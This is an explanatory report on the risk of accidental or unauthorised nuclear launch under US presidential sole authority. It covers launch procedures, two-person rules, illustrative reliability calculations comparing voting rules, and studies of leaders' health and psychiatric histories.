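# Human reliability and the risk of accidental or unauthorised nuclear launch under a single decision-maker

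## How a launch order is given and how it can go wrong

In the United States one person, the president, can lawfully order the use of nuclear weapons. The president needs nobody's agreement, and neither the armed forces nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for Congress. The usual name for this arrangement is sole authority. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, found that practically every nuclear-armed state appears to leave the decision to a single leader. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications, the network of people and equipment that carries warnings up to the leader and orders down to the forces.)

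The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's approval, but below the president a two-person rule requires at least two qualified people to take part in any critical step with a nuclear weapon or a launch order. The armed forces screen and monitor the people who do this work, and remove them from nuclear duty when doubts arise. Coded locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the correct code. Human reliability in nuclear command therefore concerns both missile officers, whom the Air Force tests and pairs with a colleague, and a president who can decide alone. Most of the public evidence about both is American, because the United States has released more of its doctrine, testimony and old documents than any other nuclear power.

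### How the president came to hold the authority

The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved the July 1945 directive for the bombing of Hiroshima. Harry Truman did not order the attack as a president would today, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described his part as "noninterference". *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, dates the shift to presidential control to 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki. Groves had told Marshall that a third bomb would be ready for the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote back by hand that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet the same day that he had stopped the atomic bombing, and that the thought of killing another 100,000 people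 was too horrible.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of the weapons to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and let the president direct it to hand weapons to the armed forces. In November 1950 Truman said that "by law" only the president could authorise use. Wellerstein points out that the Act does not cover use; Truman controlled it by not giving the military any bombs. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, he had told his defence secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.

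In May 1948 the army secretary, Kenneth Royall, asked for a formal study of who in the government should have the power to authorise the use of atomic weapons, according to the commentary in The President and the Bomb's *NSC-30, “United States Policy on Atomic Warfare”*. That September the National Security Council responded with the policy paper NSC-30, which left the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required".

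NSC-30 was an executive policy paper, and no statute since then has laid down a procedure for nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service derives the president's authority to order nuclear use from the constitutional role of commander in chief. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 runs the military chain of command through the secretary of defense unless the president directs otherwise. The working rules are in a Defense Department instruction, S-3150.07, which the public cannot read (Kos and Gibbons 2025, *A Sobering Duty*, Center for Strategic and International Studies).

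Truman took the decision on nuclear use away from the generals to make such use rarer. Defenders of the president's sole authority now usually argue that it allows a fast launch, and the launch procedure reflects that later purpose.

### From warning to launch

Planners at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters in Omaha that runs nuclear operations, prepare strike options before any crisis. They turn the president's written guidance into a set of plans, which lawyers review against the law of armed conflict. A summary goes into the "black book", which a military aide carries near the president at all times in a briefcase called the football. Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too dense for a quick decision, and planners cut it down; a former aide to Bill Clinton compared the result to a "Denny's breakfast menu". Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear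 Button*, published testimony in which Elbridge Colby, a Pentagon under secretary, said that the department was increasing the options available to the president. A president who likes none of them can ask for a new one. STRATCOM can plan a small strike fairly quickly, but a crisis would leave no time to plan one with hundreds of weapons and new objectives.

Peter Feaver, a political scientist who has worked at the National Security Council, distinguishes cases in which the military wakes up the president from cases in which the president wakes up the military. The procedure was built for the first case, and its hardest version is launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an incoming attack and before it lands. Bruce Blair, who served as a Minuteman missile launch officer in the 1970s and then spent decades interviewing the people who ran the system, set out a timeline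 for launch on warning in *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020). The timeline assumes that Russia fires only land-based missiles.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rising missiles |
| 4 | Warning teams at STRATCOM and at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, duty officers alert the president and dial in whichever advisers they can reach |
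| 9–10 | An officer at the Pentagon briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
| 10–17 | Ground radars pick up the missiles (by minute 15); the president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president names an option and proves his identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room sends the order to the crews |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, unlock their missiles and send the launch signals |
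| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |
| 35–40 | Submarines begin to launch |

This is a reconstruction, but other estimates of the president's share of the time are close to it. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten minutes, and Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he had six minutes. Missiles from a submarine near the American coast would arrive in about half the time, and Blair thought that cruise missiles fired from coastal waters might give no warning.

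Warning officers want two independent sources that rely on different physics, normally infrared satellites and ground radars, before they confirm an attack. On Blair's timeline, the radars report between the tenth and fifteenth minutes. The president's first briefing is therefore based on satellite evidence alone. The radar reports, which may or may not confirm the attack, arrive while he is deciding, and he is not required to wait for them.

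Accounts differ on how much advice the president would get. Kos and Gibbons argue that in practice an emergency conference must come before any order, which gives advisers a chance to propose something else. Blair reports that advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, even in exercises, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The officer who briefs the president and makes the recommendation may be a one-star general or a colonel. The secretary of defense has no formal role in authorising or confirming the order. General Mark Milley, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described himself as part of the "chain of communication" but outside the chain of command. Both accounts can be right, since a president can hold a conference and ignore the advice given in it.

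Once the president has chosen a plan, he identifies himself to the war room by reading a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit", that he or the aide carries. The war room then sends the crews an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles. The crews take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with the authentication codes in the message. Land-based missiles can be in the air about two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarine missiles after about fifteen, and nobody can recall them after launch.

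If the president orders a launch without a warning of attack, the order goes through the same steps, but there is no deadline from incoming warheads. General Robert Kehler, a former commander of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that the command centre would probably use the time to ask questions and call a conference. The president still has no legal duty to consult anyone.

### Where two people are needed and where one is enough

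The two-person rule is strictest at the bottom of the chain. Each squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles has five launch crews of two officers. Both officers in a crew must turn their keys at the same moment to cast the crew's single vote, and two votes launch the missiles. One officer's refusal blocks the crew's vote, so four refusals in four different crews are enough to stop a launch. Knight-Boyle observes that a launch could go ahead even if six officers refused, but this is true only if the six make up three whole crews. Any seven refusals would stop it. On a submarine, a launch reportedly takes four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer.

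There is little public information about the command centre that sits between the president and the crews. Wellerstein notes that in a 2017 Senate hearing, hopes that an order might be refused rested on officers such as the head of STRATCOM, on the understanding that a strike could not go ahead without that officer's participation. Kos and Gibbons also describe the order passing from the Pentagon to the forces through STRATCOM. Blair, however, describes the war room sending it straight to the crews, with STRATCOM receiving a copy at the same moment. The difference hardly matters in a missile attack, because the STRATCOM commander would already be in the conference. It matters a good deal if a president calls the Pentagon unprompted, because if Blair is right, the strike could be under way before the commander had a chance to object. Instruction S-3150.07 would presumably settle the point.

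At the top, one person is enough. The president alone chooses the option, gives the order and reads out the code.

The president has the authority to launch nuclear weapons but cannot physically launch them himself. The biscuit only identifies him, though popular accounts say he has "the nuclear codes". The military has always held the codes that authenticate a launch order to the crews, as Blair stressed, and it has always held the unlock codes too. A number of officers therefore have some or all of the physical ability to launch, but not the authority. In Truman's day the weapons had no locks, so anyone who had a bomb could set it off, and the only way to keep authority and ability separate was to keep the bombs in civilian custody. Locks and codes now keep them separate while the forces hold the weapons ready to fire.

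### Four ways to a wrong launch

An accidental launch results from a technical fault or human mistake, without an order from anyone with authority. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. A launch caused by that mistake would have been accidental even if the crews had acted correctly.

In an unauthorised launch, people who have or acquire the ability to launch deliberately use it without legal authority. Blair worried about this more than most because the codes needed to issue a valid order were spread through the military during the Cold War and, as far as he could learn, had never been recalled. He wrote that crews like his own could not have distinguished an order approved by the president from one sent by somebody else with the right codes. He also thought there was a remote possibility that a cyberattack could fire missiles. Knight-Boyle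 judges the chance of any launch without a presidential order to be extremely low because of the locks, paired keys and identity codes. That judgement is based on the system's design, and neither writer gives a numerical probability.

The other two failures begin with a valid order from the president. The order may be unsound because the warning behind it is false. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official who worked on nuclear plans, told Knight-Boyle that officers can have very high confidence in a warning but almost never certainty. Yet General Lee Butler, who once commanded the strategic forces, said that planners had "powerfully biased" the president's decision towards launching before the first enemy warhead landed. Even a true warning can produce an unsound order if the president panics. One retired general's recollection of an exercise gives an example. He told Blair that he was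 standing beside Carter when Carter reacted angrily to a limited Soviet strike by ordering a massive one, which would have all but guaranteed that the Soviet Union attacked with all the forces it had held in reserve.

An order may also be unsound because the leader is impaired by illness, drink, drugs or exhaustion. Wellerstein thinks the usual image of a president who goes mad on a quiet day is a poor guide to the danger, since mental illness is often subtle and methodical, crises are frequent, and a bad decision may take only poor judgement and hawkish advisers. Weaver, speaking from inside the system, was not very worried about a president who simply "went crazy", but said there was not much protection against one who was erratic in a war.

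Codes and two-person rules are used to verify who gave a launch order and whether it arrived intact, but not whether the order is wise. Suppose a president, drunk or frightened, picks a ready-made strike on Russia during a crisis. The code on the card matches because he is the president, and the war room sends the crews a message with the right authentication codes. Two officers in a bunker compare the codes, find that they agree and turn their keys together. Every check has worked as designed. The result would be the same if a sober president acted on a false alarm.

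The crews could not supply the missing test themselves, because they did not know the circumstances behind their orders. One night in 1973, Blair and his crewmate were ordered to make their missiles ready to fire. They did not know that Richard Nixon had gone to bed, "under the influence" by Blair's account, and that his aides had raised the alert without him.

The closest thing to a check on an order's content is officers' duty to refuse an illegal order. The Center for a New American Security's *The President (Probably) Isn't Going To Nuke Anything This Week* (2021) rejects the idea that presidents can use nuclear weapons in any way they personally wish. But a lawful order can still be unwise. Lawyers have already cleared the options in the black book, and Feaver told the Senate that officers presume an order that comes through the chain of command is legal. An order based on a false warning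 would look like self-defence to everyone who had seen the warning. Blair said a president could "definitely" get a strike carried out without sufficient cause, especially by choosing an existing plan against a recognised adversary.

### The always/never dilemma

The people who built the system faced two demands, which *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) states as a strict requirement. The forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, in any conditions, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority. In this always/never dilemma, measures that serve one demand tend to weaken the other. A lock that stops a rogue crew may also stop a loyal one that has lost contact with Washington. The voting rule for Minuteman crews is a compromise. It requires two votes out of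 five, which guards against a single bad crew but still lets the squadron fire after an attack has destroyed three of its bunkers.

The "never" side of that requirement does not cover an unsound order from the president. The order is authorised, so the system is meant to carry it out promptly and in any conditions. Anything that makes the forces more certain to obey a sound order does the same for an unsound one.

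Presidents have not always kept sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons. Dwight Eisenhower feared that a Soviet attack would stop his orders from reaching commanders, so in the late 1950s he gave some of them advance permission to use nuclear weapons, a practice known as predelegation. Standing orders from 1957 to 1968 provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson changed those orders after all the advisers who met him in October 1968 recommended it. Later administrations withdrew the remaining advance permissions because, as Kehler put it, "the risks outweighed the benefits". Knight-Boyle dates the end of the last formal grant to 1992, while Blair dates it to about 1993. Submarine crews were technically able to fire without a code from outside until 1997.

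Blair doubted that the matter was settled. The command network is still vulnerable to a first strike, and he expected that a president who chose to ride out an attack would almost certainly have to decide, during the same emergency conference, whether to delegate launch authority again.

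## What reliability calculations show about one decision-maker and several

Reliability engineers have formulas for the risk that a person with sole authority becomes unfit to use it, and for the risk that a required second approver fails to catch the first person's mistakes. These formulas need failure rates, most of which are unknown for nuclear decisions, so the percentages below are illustrative unless a named source supplies them. They are much more useful for comparing arrangements than for estimating the risk of any one.

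### How long one leader stays

Suppose that a leader who takes office in good health has a 1% chance each year of developing a lasting impairment, such as dementia. This rate is illustrative, though researchers have measured how often real leaders fall ill. The chance that the impairment will begin within n years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 4% over 4 years, 18% over 20 and 33% over 40.

If leaders become impaired at a constant rate, frequent replacement does not prevent impairment, but it does shorten each case, provided the successor is healthy. Over forty years, ten leaders serving four-year terms each have about a 4% chance of becoming impaired, which gives about 0.39 expected cases. For one leader who stays all forty years, the figure is 0.33, which is lower only because someone who is already impaired cannot become impaired again.

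| Length of tenure | Chance that impairment begins | Average length of an impairment | Expected share of time under an impaired leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4% | 2 years | 2% |
| 8 years | 8% | 4 years | 4% |
| 20 years | 18% | 10 years | 9% |
| 30 years | 26% | 16 years | 14% |
| 40 years | 33% | 21 years | 18% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT), where r is the yearly rate and T is the tenure in years. For short tenures this is close to rT/2, so doubling the tenure roughly doubles the exposure.

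Engineers face the same problem with standby equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission circulated a draft manual on human error in power plants in October 1980. It gives the share of time that a machine is unavailable as p × d / T, where p is the chance that someone leaves it disconnected after a test, d is the average time before anyone notices, and T is the time between tests. In one example, a technician forgets to reconnect a back-up generator after 1% of weekly tests, and an inspector misses a tenth of those lapses. The generator is then unavailable 0.1% of the time. Adding another check four days later, with a 5% chance of missing the fault, cuts that to 0.06%.

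An election or a term limit restricts how long an impaired leader can stay in office, just as the weekly test restricts how long a generator fault can go unnoticed. With a 4% chance of onset, an average impairment of two years and a four-year term, the formula gives 2%, as in the table. The same formula can be used to estimate the effect of checks during a term. Suppose that a yearly medical examination caught half of the impairments present and led straight to removal. The average impairment would last about a year and a half, and the share of time under an impaired leader would be no more than about 1.5%, however long the tenure. That is slightly better than four-year terms with no examination, but somebody would need the power to remove the leader.

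Assuming a constant rate of onset understates the risk of long tenures if the rate actually rises over time. If the yearly rate starts at 1% and doubles every ten years, instead of staying at 1%, the chance of onset over thirty years is about 64% rather than 26%, and the share of time under an impaired leader is about 26% rather than 14%. The figures for a four-year term barely change. A change of leader resets a rate that rises with time in office, but lowers one that rises with age only if the successor is younger.

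None of this applies to short impairments. A leader who is drunk or exhausted on 1% of nights is a danger on 1% of nights, regardless of tenure. These states also tend to coincide with crises, which cause sleeplessness and fear and also give leaders reasons to launch.

The chance that some leader is impaired also rises with the number of nuclear-armed countries. If nine leaders each spent 2% of their time impaired, the chance that at least one was impaired at any given moment would be about one in six. At 14% each, it would be nearly three in four.

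### From an impaired leader to a launch

Most impaired leaders never order a nuclear strike. The yearly risk that one does, and that missiles fly, is a product:

P(impaired) × P(orders a launch, if impaired) × P(order is carried out)

If the probability that the decision-maker is impaired is 2%, and the other two factors are 1% a year and 50%, multiplying the three gives a risk of one in 10,000 a year. Thirty-year tenures raise the probability of impairment to 14% and the risk to seven in 10,000 a year.

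P(impaired) has the best data, because historians and doctors have studied leaders' illnesses, although a recorded illness does not necessarily mean that a leader's judgement about a launch was impaired. The evidence for P(order is carried out) is indirect and comes from officers' testimony, surveys and experiments. There is no direct evidence for P(orders a launch, if impaired).

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but this is only weak evidence that an impaired leader is very unlikely to order a launch and have the forces obey. Counting each country separately, nuclear-armed states have been through roughly 500 years of government. If leaders were impaired for 5% of that time, the record covers 25 impaired years. When an event has not happened in n trials, a rate of up to about 3/n is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence. The record therefore cannot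 rule out a 12% (3/25) yearly chance that an impaired leader gives the order and the forces obey. The true figure is probably far lower, but the reasons for thinking so have to come from other evidence.

Comparisons are more reliable. Cutting tenures from thirty years to four divides the product by about seven, whatever the values of the two poorly known factors, as long as tenure does not affect them. But it may well affect them, because a leader who has been in power for thirty years has had time to promote officers who obey, which would also raise P(order is carried out).

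If a false warning misleads a healthy leader, the chain begins with the false alarm instead. Analysts have based yearly estimates of nuclear war risk partly on records of such alarms.

### What a second approver adds

Suppose each of two people would approve an unsound order 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both would approve it 0.01% of the time, a hundredfold improvement. The NRC draft calls that degree of independence "most unusual". Two people who work together tend to fail together, which engineers call dependent failure.

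Guttmann and Swain, in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, the final version of the manual from 1983, handled this with five levels of dependence. Each level has an equation for the chance that the second person errs, given that the first already has. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reduced the five equations to one, a + (1 − a) × p. Here p is the second person's ordinary error rate, and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. (THERP is the name of the handbook's method.)

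| Dependence | a | Chance that the second errs, given that the first has | With p = 1% | Both err | Improvement on one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | p | 1% | 0.01% | 100 times |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 6% | 0.06% | 17 times |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 15% | 0.15% | 6.6 times |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + p) / 2 | 50.5% | 0.5% | 2 times |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1% | none |

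Once there is any real dependence between two approvers, the second one's skill hardly matters. Under moderate dependence, a second approver with an error rate of 0.1% instead of 1% would still miss about 14% of the first one's mistakes. Choosing a more independent second approver would reduce missed mistakes far more than training the existing one.

The values of a are judgements. According to the NRC draft, Swain and Guttmann rejected a logarithmic scale because it gave joint error rates too low to believe, and another scale that put low dependence at a quarter because the jump from zero was too big. Yang and Park found no documented technical basis for the values they chose, which analysts have used unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park's own preliminary estimates, from students starting up a simulated reactor, run from 20% to 100%, all above the handbook's moderate level.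 But each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials with only one or two double failures, and every pair of actions they tabulated had at least one. The same student also performed both actions in a pair, so the experiment is better evidence about one person repeating a mistake than about two people making the same one.

An analyst using the NRC draft chooses the level of dependence between two people by asking how close together they work, in place and time, and how similar they are in status, training and responsibility. The two officers in a Minuteman launch centre sit in the same room, have much the same training and check the same message at the same time, so their dependence is at least moderate on those criteria.

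A large difference in rank can weaken a check just as much. Bott (1995), in *A Human Reliability Analysis of a Nuclear Explosives Dismantlement*, applied the handbook's method to technicians who dismantle warheads under a two-person rule at the Pantex plant in Texas. Bott expected a second technician to be a poor check when the two differed widely in seniority, or when a task was so detailed that checking it took effort. The second person seemed to help most with skipped steps and less with clumsy handling. A defence secretary asked to approve a president's launch order would have both problems, as the president's subordinate and, in all likelihood, a political ally who had heard the same briefing.

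The shared briefing may matter most. In one of the NRC draft's examples, a customer gives a tax firm a wrong but believable record of expenses, so the return is wrong even if the firm's arithmetic is perfect. Similarly, approvers who all rely on the same satellite warning can reason correctly and still approve an unsound order if the warning is false. If a fifth of each person's 1% error rate comes from bad information that reaches everybody, 0.2% of unsound orders get through however many approvers there are, and going from two approvers to ten makes almost no difference.

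Checks also catch glaring errors better than plausible ones. In another of the draft's worked examples, a technician calibrates three instruments with test equipment that is set up wrongly. The technician fails to notice about one time in ten if the fault makes all three readings slightly off, and one time in a thousand if it makes them wildly off. Both numbers are the analysts' judgement, but it is easy to believe that larger errors are noticed more often. This suggests that a second approver would be much better at stopping a strike out of the blue than an ill-judged one in the middle of a crisis.

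These calculations borrow a method developed for a different kind of work. Swain and Guttmann had most confidence in it for routine tasks that follow rules, such as comparing two codes. Bott did not estimate probabilities for situations that call for fresh judgement, and thought it impossible to do so for deliberate breaches of procedure. In a later NRC model, published in 2021, the analyst works out how the first failure changes the situation for the next person. That fits launch approval better, because once the president has said yes, the second approver has to decide whether to defy the president as well as whether to launch.

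There is also little proof that second checks work as well as people assume. Watson and Sides found in *Check Mate* that hazardous industries rely on two-person checks despite a lack of evidence for them. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024) reports that a review of double-checking medicines in hospitals found insufficient evidence of benefit.

### The price in refused orders

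The always/never dilemma arises here because a person who can stop an unsound order can also stop a justified one. Suppose each of two approvers wrongly refuses 5% of justified orders. If both must agree and they decide independently, they will block 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of justified orders.

If each approver has a probability p of approving an unsound order and r of refusing a justified one, adding a second approver lowers the chance of a wrongful approval by (1 − a) × p(1 − p) and raises the chance of a wrongful refusal by (1 − a) × r(1 − r). Here a is the degree of dependence between the approvers, assumed to be the same for both kinds of error. Dependence shrinks both effects by the same factor, so a second approver who is nearly a copy of the first has little effect on either error. With p at 1% and r at 5%, wrongful refusals rise by about 4.8 percentage points for each percentage point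 by which wrongful approvals fall, whatever the level of dependence.

On these figures, the second approver is worth having only if unsound orders outweigh justified ones by about five to one, with each weighted by how often it arises and how much harm a mistake does. Someone who thinks a justified order for an immediate launch will almost never arise should readily accept that this condition is met, but someone who thinks the certainty of retaliation is what prevents an attack will not.

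Other voting rules offer better trade-offs. The table compares them, first assuming that each person's errors are independent, and then assuming that a fifth of each person's errors are shared by everyone.

| Who must approve | Unsound orders approved, independent | Justified orders refused, independent | Unsound orders approved, a fifth shared | Justified orders refused, a fifth shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
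| One person | 1% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Either of two | 2% | 0.25% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 9.75% | 0.21% | 8.8% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% | 0.22% | 1.5% |
| All of three | 0.0001% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 12.5% |

Requiring two of three people to agree leads to fewer wrongful approvals and fewer wrongful refusals than relying on one person, even when the three share some errors. With shared errors, it also stops almost as many unsound orders as requiring both of two people to agree, with about a sixth as many wrongful refusals. Letting either of two people approve a launch, as predelegation does, makes retaliation more certain but nearly doubles wrongful approvals compared with one person.

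The Minuteman rule of two crews out of five strongly favours carrying out launch orders over blocking unsound ones. If every officer wrongly refused 5% of justified orders, independently of the others, a squadron would fail to fire only about 0.04% of the time. If every officer refused 20% of unsound orders, the squadron would still fire about 94% of the time, and at a 50% refusal rate it would fire 37% of the time.

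A rule that requires several approvers works less well when time is short, because an approver whom the war room cannot reach counts as a refusal. If it could reach the second approver in time in only 80% of emergencies, a fifth of justified orders would fail for that reason alone. Wellerstein discusses a related worry, that an enemy could paralyse the system by eliminating one of the people it depends on. Authority could pass to one person under conditions set in advance, which would give an enemy less to gain from such an attack. But the country would then be back to a single decision-maker, the case in the table's first row, probably in the most rushed emergencies, when a leader has least time to recognise a false warning.

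### How added safeguards can reduce safety

The calculations so far assume that people behave the same way after someone adds a safeguard. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that they often do not, and that putting more guards on nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 2001 could make the facilities less secure. He gave three reasons: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

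Common-mode error means that added parts can bring down the whole system instead of backing it up. A new guard, for example, may work for the attackers. If one guard in a thousand does, a force of ten has a 1% chance of including one, and a force of a hundred has a nearly 10% chance. In nuclear command, this risk applies most directly to people who gain the ability to launch, such as additional holders of codes. An approver who can only veto a launch cannot start a war alone, though he can block a justified order or leak one.

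Social shirking means that people take less care when they know somebody else is checking. The dependence formulas give a rough idea of how far individual care can slip before a second approver adds no protection. Under moderate dependence, two approvers whose individual error rates had drifted from 1% to a little over 5% would be no better than one careful person. Under high dependence, a drift to 2% would be enough. In an extreme case from the NRC draft, Swain and Guttmann estimated a 90% chance that a supervisor who gave a spoken instruction goes on believing, wrongly, that the operator carried it out.

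*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's argument by simulating a simple security system and adding guards to it. The results supported two of his three hypotheses, including the one on common-mode error. The model of guards was generic, so it is better evidence about the logic of the argument than about the size of the effect in a launch chain.

Sagan had earlier studied the record of American nuclear forces in the Cold War. He concluded that they had performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected", in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. He blamed their failures on the limits of organisations in general rather than on incompetence. On that view, a new safeguard would run into the same limits as the old ones.

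The remaining part of the argument is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. A president might threaten more freely, or order a strike on weaker evidence, believing that the second approver would stop anything foolish. Under moderate dependence the second approver cuts wrongful approvals by a factor of 6.6, so a president who gave unsound orders seven times as often would more than cancel that gain.

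## Studies of leaders' health, age and time in office

Researchers have not observed an ill or ageing leader deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, so they have studied leaders' medical histories, lifespans, speeches and wars. Most of their results help to estimate how often leaders are impaired. A smaller number of statistical studies test whether older or longer-serving leaders are quicker to use force.

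### Illness among leaders of nuclear-armed states

Nick Wilson and George Thomson of the University of Otago in New Zealand and the independent researcher Matt Boyd published a study of leaders' health in the journal *BMC Research Notes* in July 2025. They collected biographical data on 51 dead leaders of the nine nuclear-armed states. Eight had died in office of chronic disease, five of them from heart attacks or strokes. Another 15 had left office with health problems that may have hastened their departure. Together, these 23 leaders made up 45% of the group.

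The paper's other percentages are based on smaller groups. It gives the eight deaths as 17%, which fits 8 out of 47, and the 15 departures as 38%, which fits 15 out of 39. The first figure seems to exclude four leaders who died in office from other causes, and the second seems to count only leaders who left office alive. Four leaders of nuclear-armed states did die violently in office. Assassins killed John F. Kennedy, Indira Gandhi and Yitzhak Rabin, and Zia-ul-Haq of Pakistan died in a plane crash.

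The public record suggests that the eight were Joseph Stalin, Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko in the Soviet Union, Mao Zedong in China, Kim Jong Il in North Korea, Georges Pompidou in France and Levi Eshkol in Israel. All died of illness in office after their countries had acquired nuclear weapons. Six of them ruled one-party states, where no election or term limit could have removed them first.

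The evidence for impairment is weaker than the evidence for illness. The eight had an average of 3.9 recorded health conditions each (range one to ten), and the 15 had an average of 2.9. These included personality disorders, depression, alcohol and drug problems, and dementia. The paper concludes that all 15 "plausibly" performed worse in office as a result, and Wilson told the university's press office "probably". But having several chronic conditions is common for people in their sixties and seventies, and the study had no comparison group of other senior politicians of the same age. The number of recorded conditions also depends on how much biographers could find out, so an American president whose doctors' papers are open to historians will appear sicker than a North Korean leader with the same illnesses.

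The 45% figure is probably too high because the sample includes only dead leaders. A leader who dies in office enters the sample at once, while one who retires in good health at 55 may not enter it for thirty years. If 30 former leaders of these countries were still alive and none had left because of illness, adding them would cut the share from 45% to 28%.

Even if the share of leaders who were impaired is correct, the share of time under an impaired leader also depends on how long the impairments and terms in office lasted. If each of the 23 was impaired for one year and the 51 served an average of six years, an impaired leader was in charge for about 7.5% of the time. Both durations are guesses, but the result is close to the 5% assumed earlier to estimate the number of impaired years in the historical record.

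The nuclear danger varied widely among the leaders Wilson names. Ariel Sharon fell into a coma after a stroke and could not give orders, so the danger was a gap in authority. Menachem Begin spent his last year as Israeli prime minister isolated at home with severe depression, which seems more likely to have stopped him from acting than to have made him rash. Richard Nixon drank heavily, including during the 1973 crisis in which his aides raised the nuclear alert without him.

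Wilson also connects illness with bad decisions. Kennedy was in poor health in 1961 and 1962, with back pain and Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands, and he took anabolic steroids and amphetamines. In 1961 he approved the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and performed badly at a summit with Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna. But during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, he held out against advisers who wanted air strikes. If illness explains the poor decisions, it should also have impaired this good one to some degree.

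Wilson comes closest to linking illness with a nuclear crisis. He thinks Khrushchev's poor mental health probably contributed to his triggering the Berlin and Cuban crises. But Khrushchev also had ordinary political reasons for both. Refugees were leaving East Germany through Berlin in large numbers, and the United States had missiles in Turkey and had recently backed an invasion of Cuba. The biographical evidence cannot show that a healthier Soviet leader would have acted differently.

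Some of the same researchers have studied the prime ministers of New Zealand, which is only a rough comparison because it has no nuclear weapons. They found that at least four had performed worse in office, three because of poor health and one, Robert Muldoon, because of heavy drinking. Others were ill without such obvious effects. According to *Case studies of health impaired prime ministers in Aotearoa New Zealand*, Richard Seddon ran several important ministries despite heart trouble until a heart attack killed him on a voyage home from Australia in 1906.

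### Psychiatric histories of American presidents

In 2006, Duke University psychiatrists Jonathan Davidson, Kathryn Connor and Marvin Swartz reviewed biographies of the first 37 American presidents. They concluded that 18 had met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder at some time in their lives. According to Duke Today's *An Old Paper on Presidential Mental Health Gets New Attention* (2018), the symptoms had to fit the diagnostic definition, persist, and change the president's personality, relationships or capacity for work in a way that other people noticed and that led to treatment.

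In ten cases, or 27%, the disorder appeared during the presidency. In most of these it "probably impaired job performance", according to the study, as quoted in History News Network's *Presidents & Their Medical Conditions*. Franklin Pierce lost his son in a railway accident just before his inauguration in 1853 and apparently sank into a deep depression. William Howard Taft coped with the job by overeating until he developed sleep apnoea, which may explain his administration's lack of direction. Both men seem to have become passive, which in a nuclear crisis would be more likely to delay a justified order than to produce an unsound one.

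The 49% lifetime figure was in line with national rates, according to the BBC's *The mental rigours of being US president*. The comparison is loose because researchers measure national rates by interviewing living people of both sexes, whereas the psychiatrists relied on written accounts of dead presidents, all of them men. Taken at face value, it means that the path to the presidency does not screen out mental illness. A study of British members of Parliament, cited by the University of Otago, used a closer comparison group and found that MPs were 34% more likely to have mental health problems than other people on high incomes.

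Only five of the 37 presidents, from Truman to Nixon, had nuclear weapons. The psychiatrists also did not think that a diagnosis made someone unfit for office. Swartz said that "you can't connect mental illness with a lack of fitness", and Davidson, in History News Network's *West Wing Blues*, took the results as hopeful evidence that people with depression can still do the job. According to a review of *Downing Street Blues*, Davidson's later history of British prime ministers, he put the share with bipolar disorder as high as 16% and suggested that some of them may have served the country better in wartime than more cautious people would have.

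All these diagnoses were made at a distance, which American psychiatrists' professional ethics forbid for living public figures. The American Psychiatric Association adopted its "Goldwater Rule" in 1973, after Barry Goldwater, a presidential candidate in 1964, successfully sued over published claims by psychiatrists that he was unfit. The rule requires psychiatrists to examine a person before making a diagnosis and to obtain consent before disclosing it. Swartz asked the association's ethicist whether the 2006 paper had broken the rule. The ethicist replied that the paper should not have made diagnoses, but that its conclusions were qualified enough to be acceptable.

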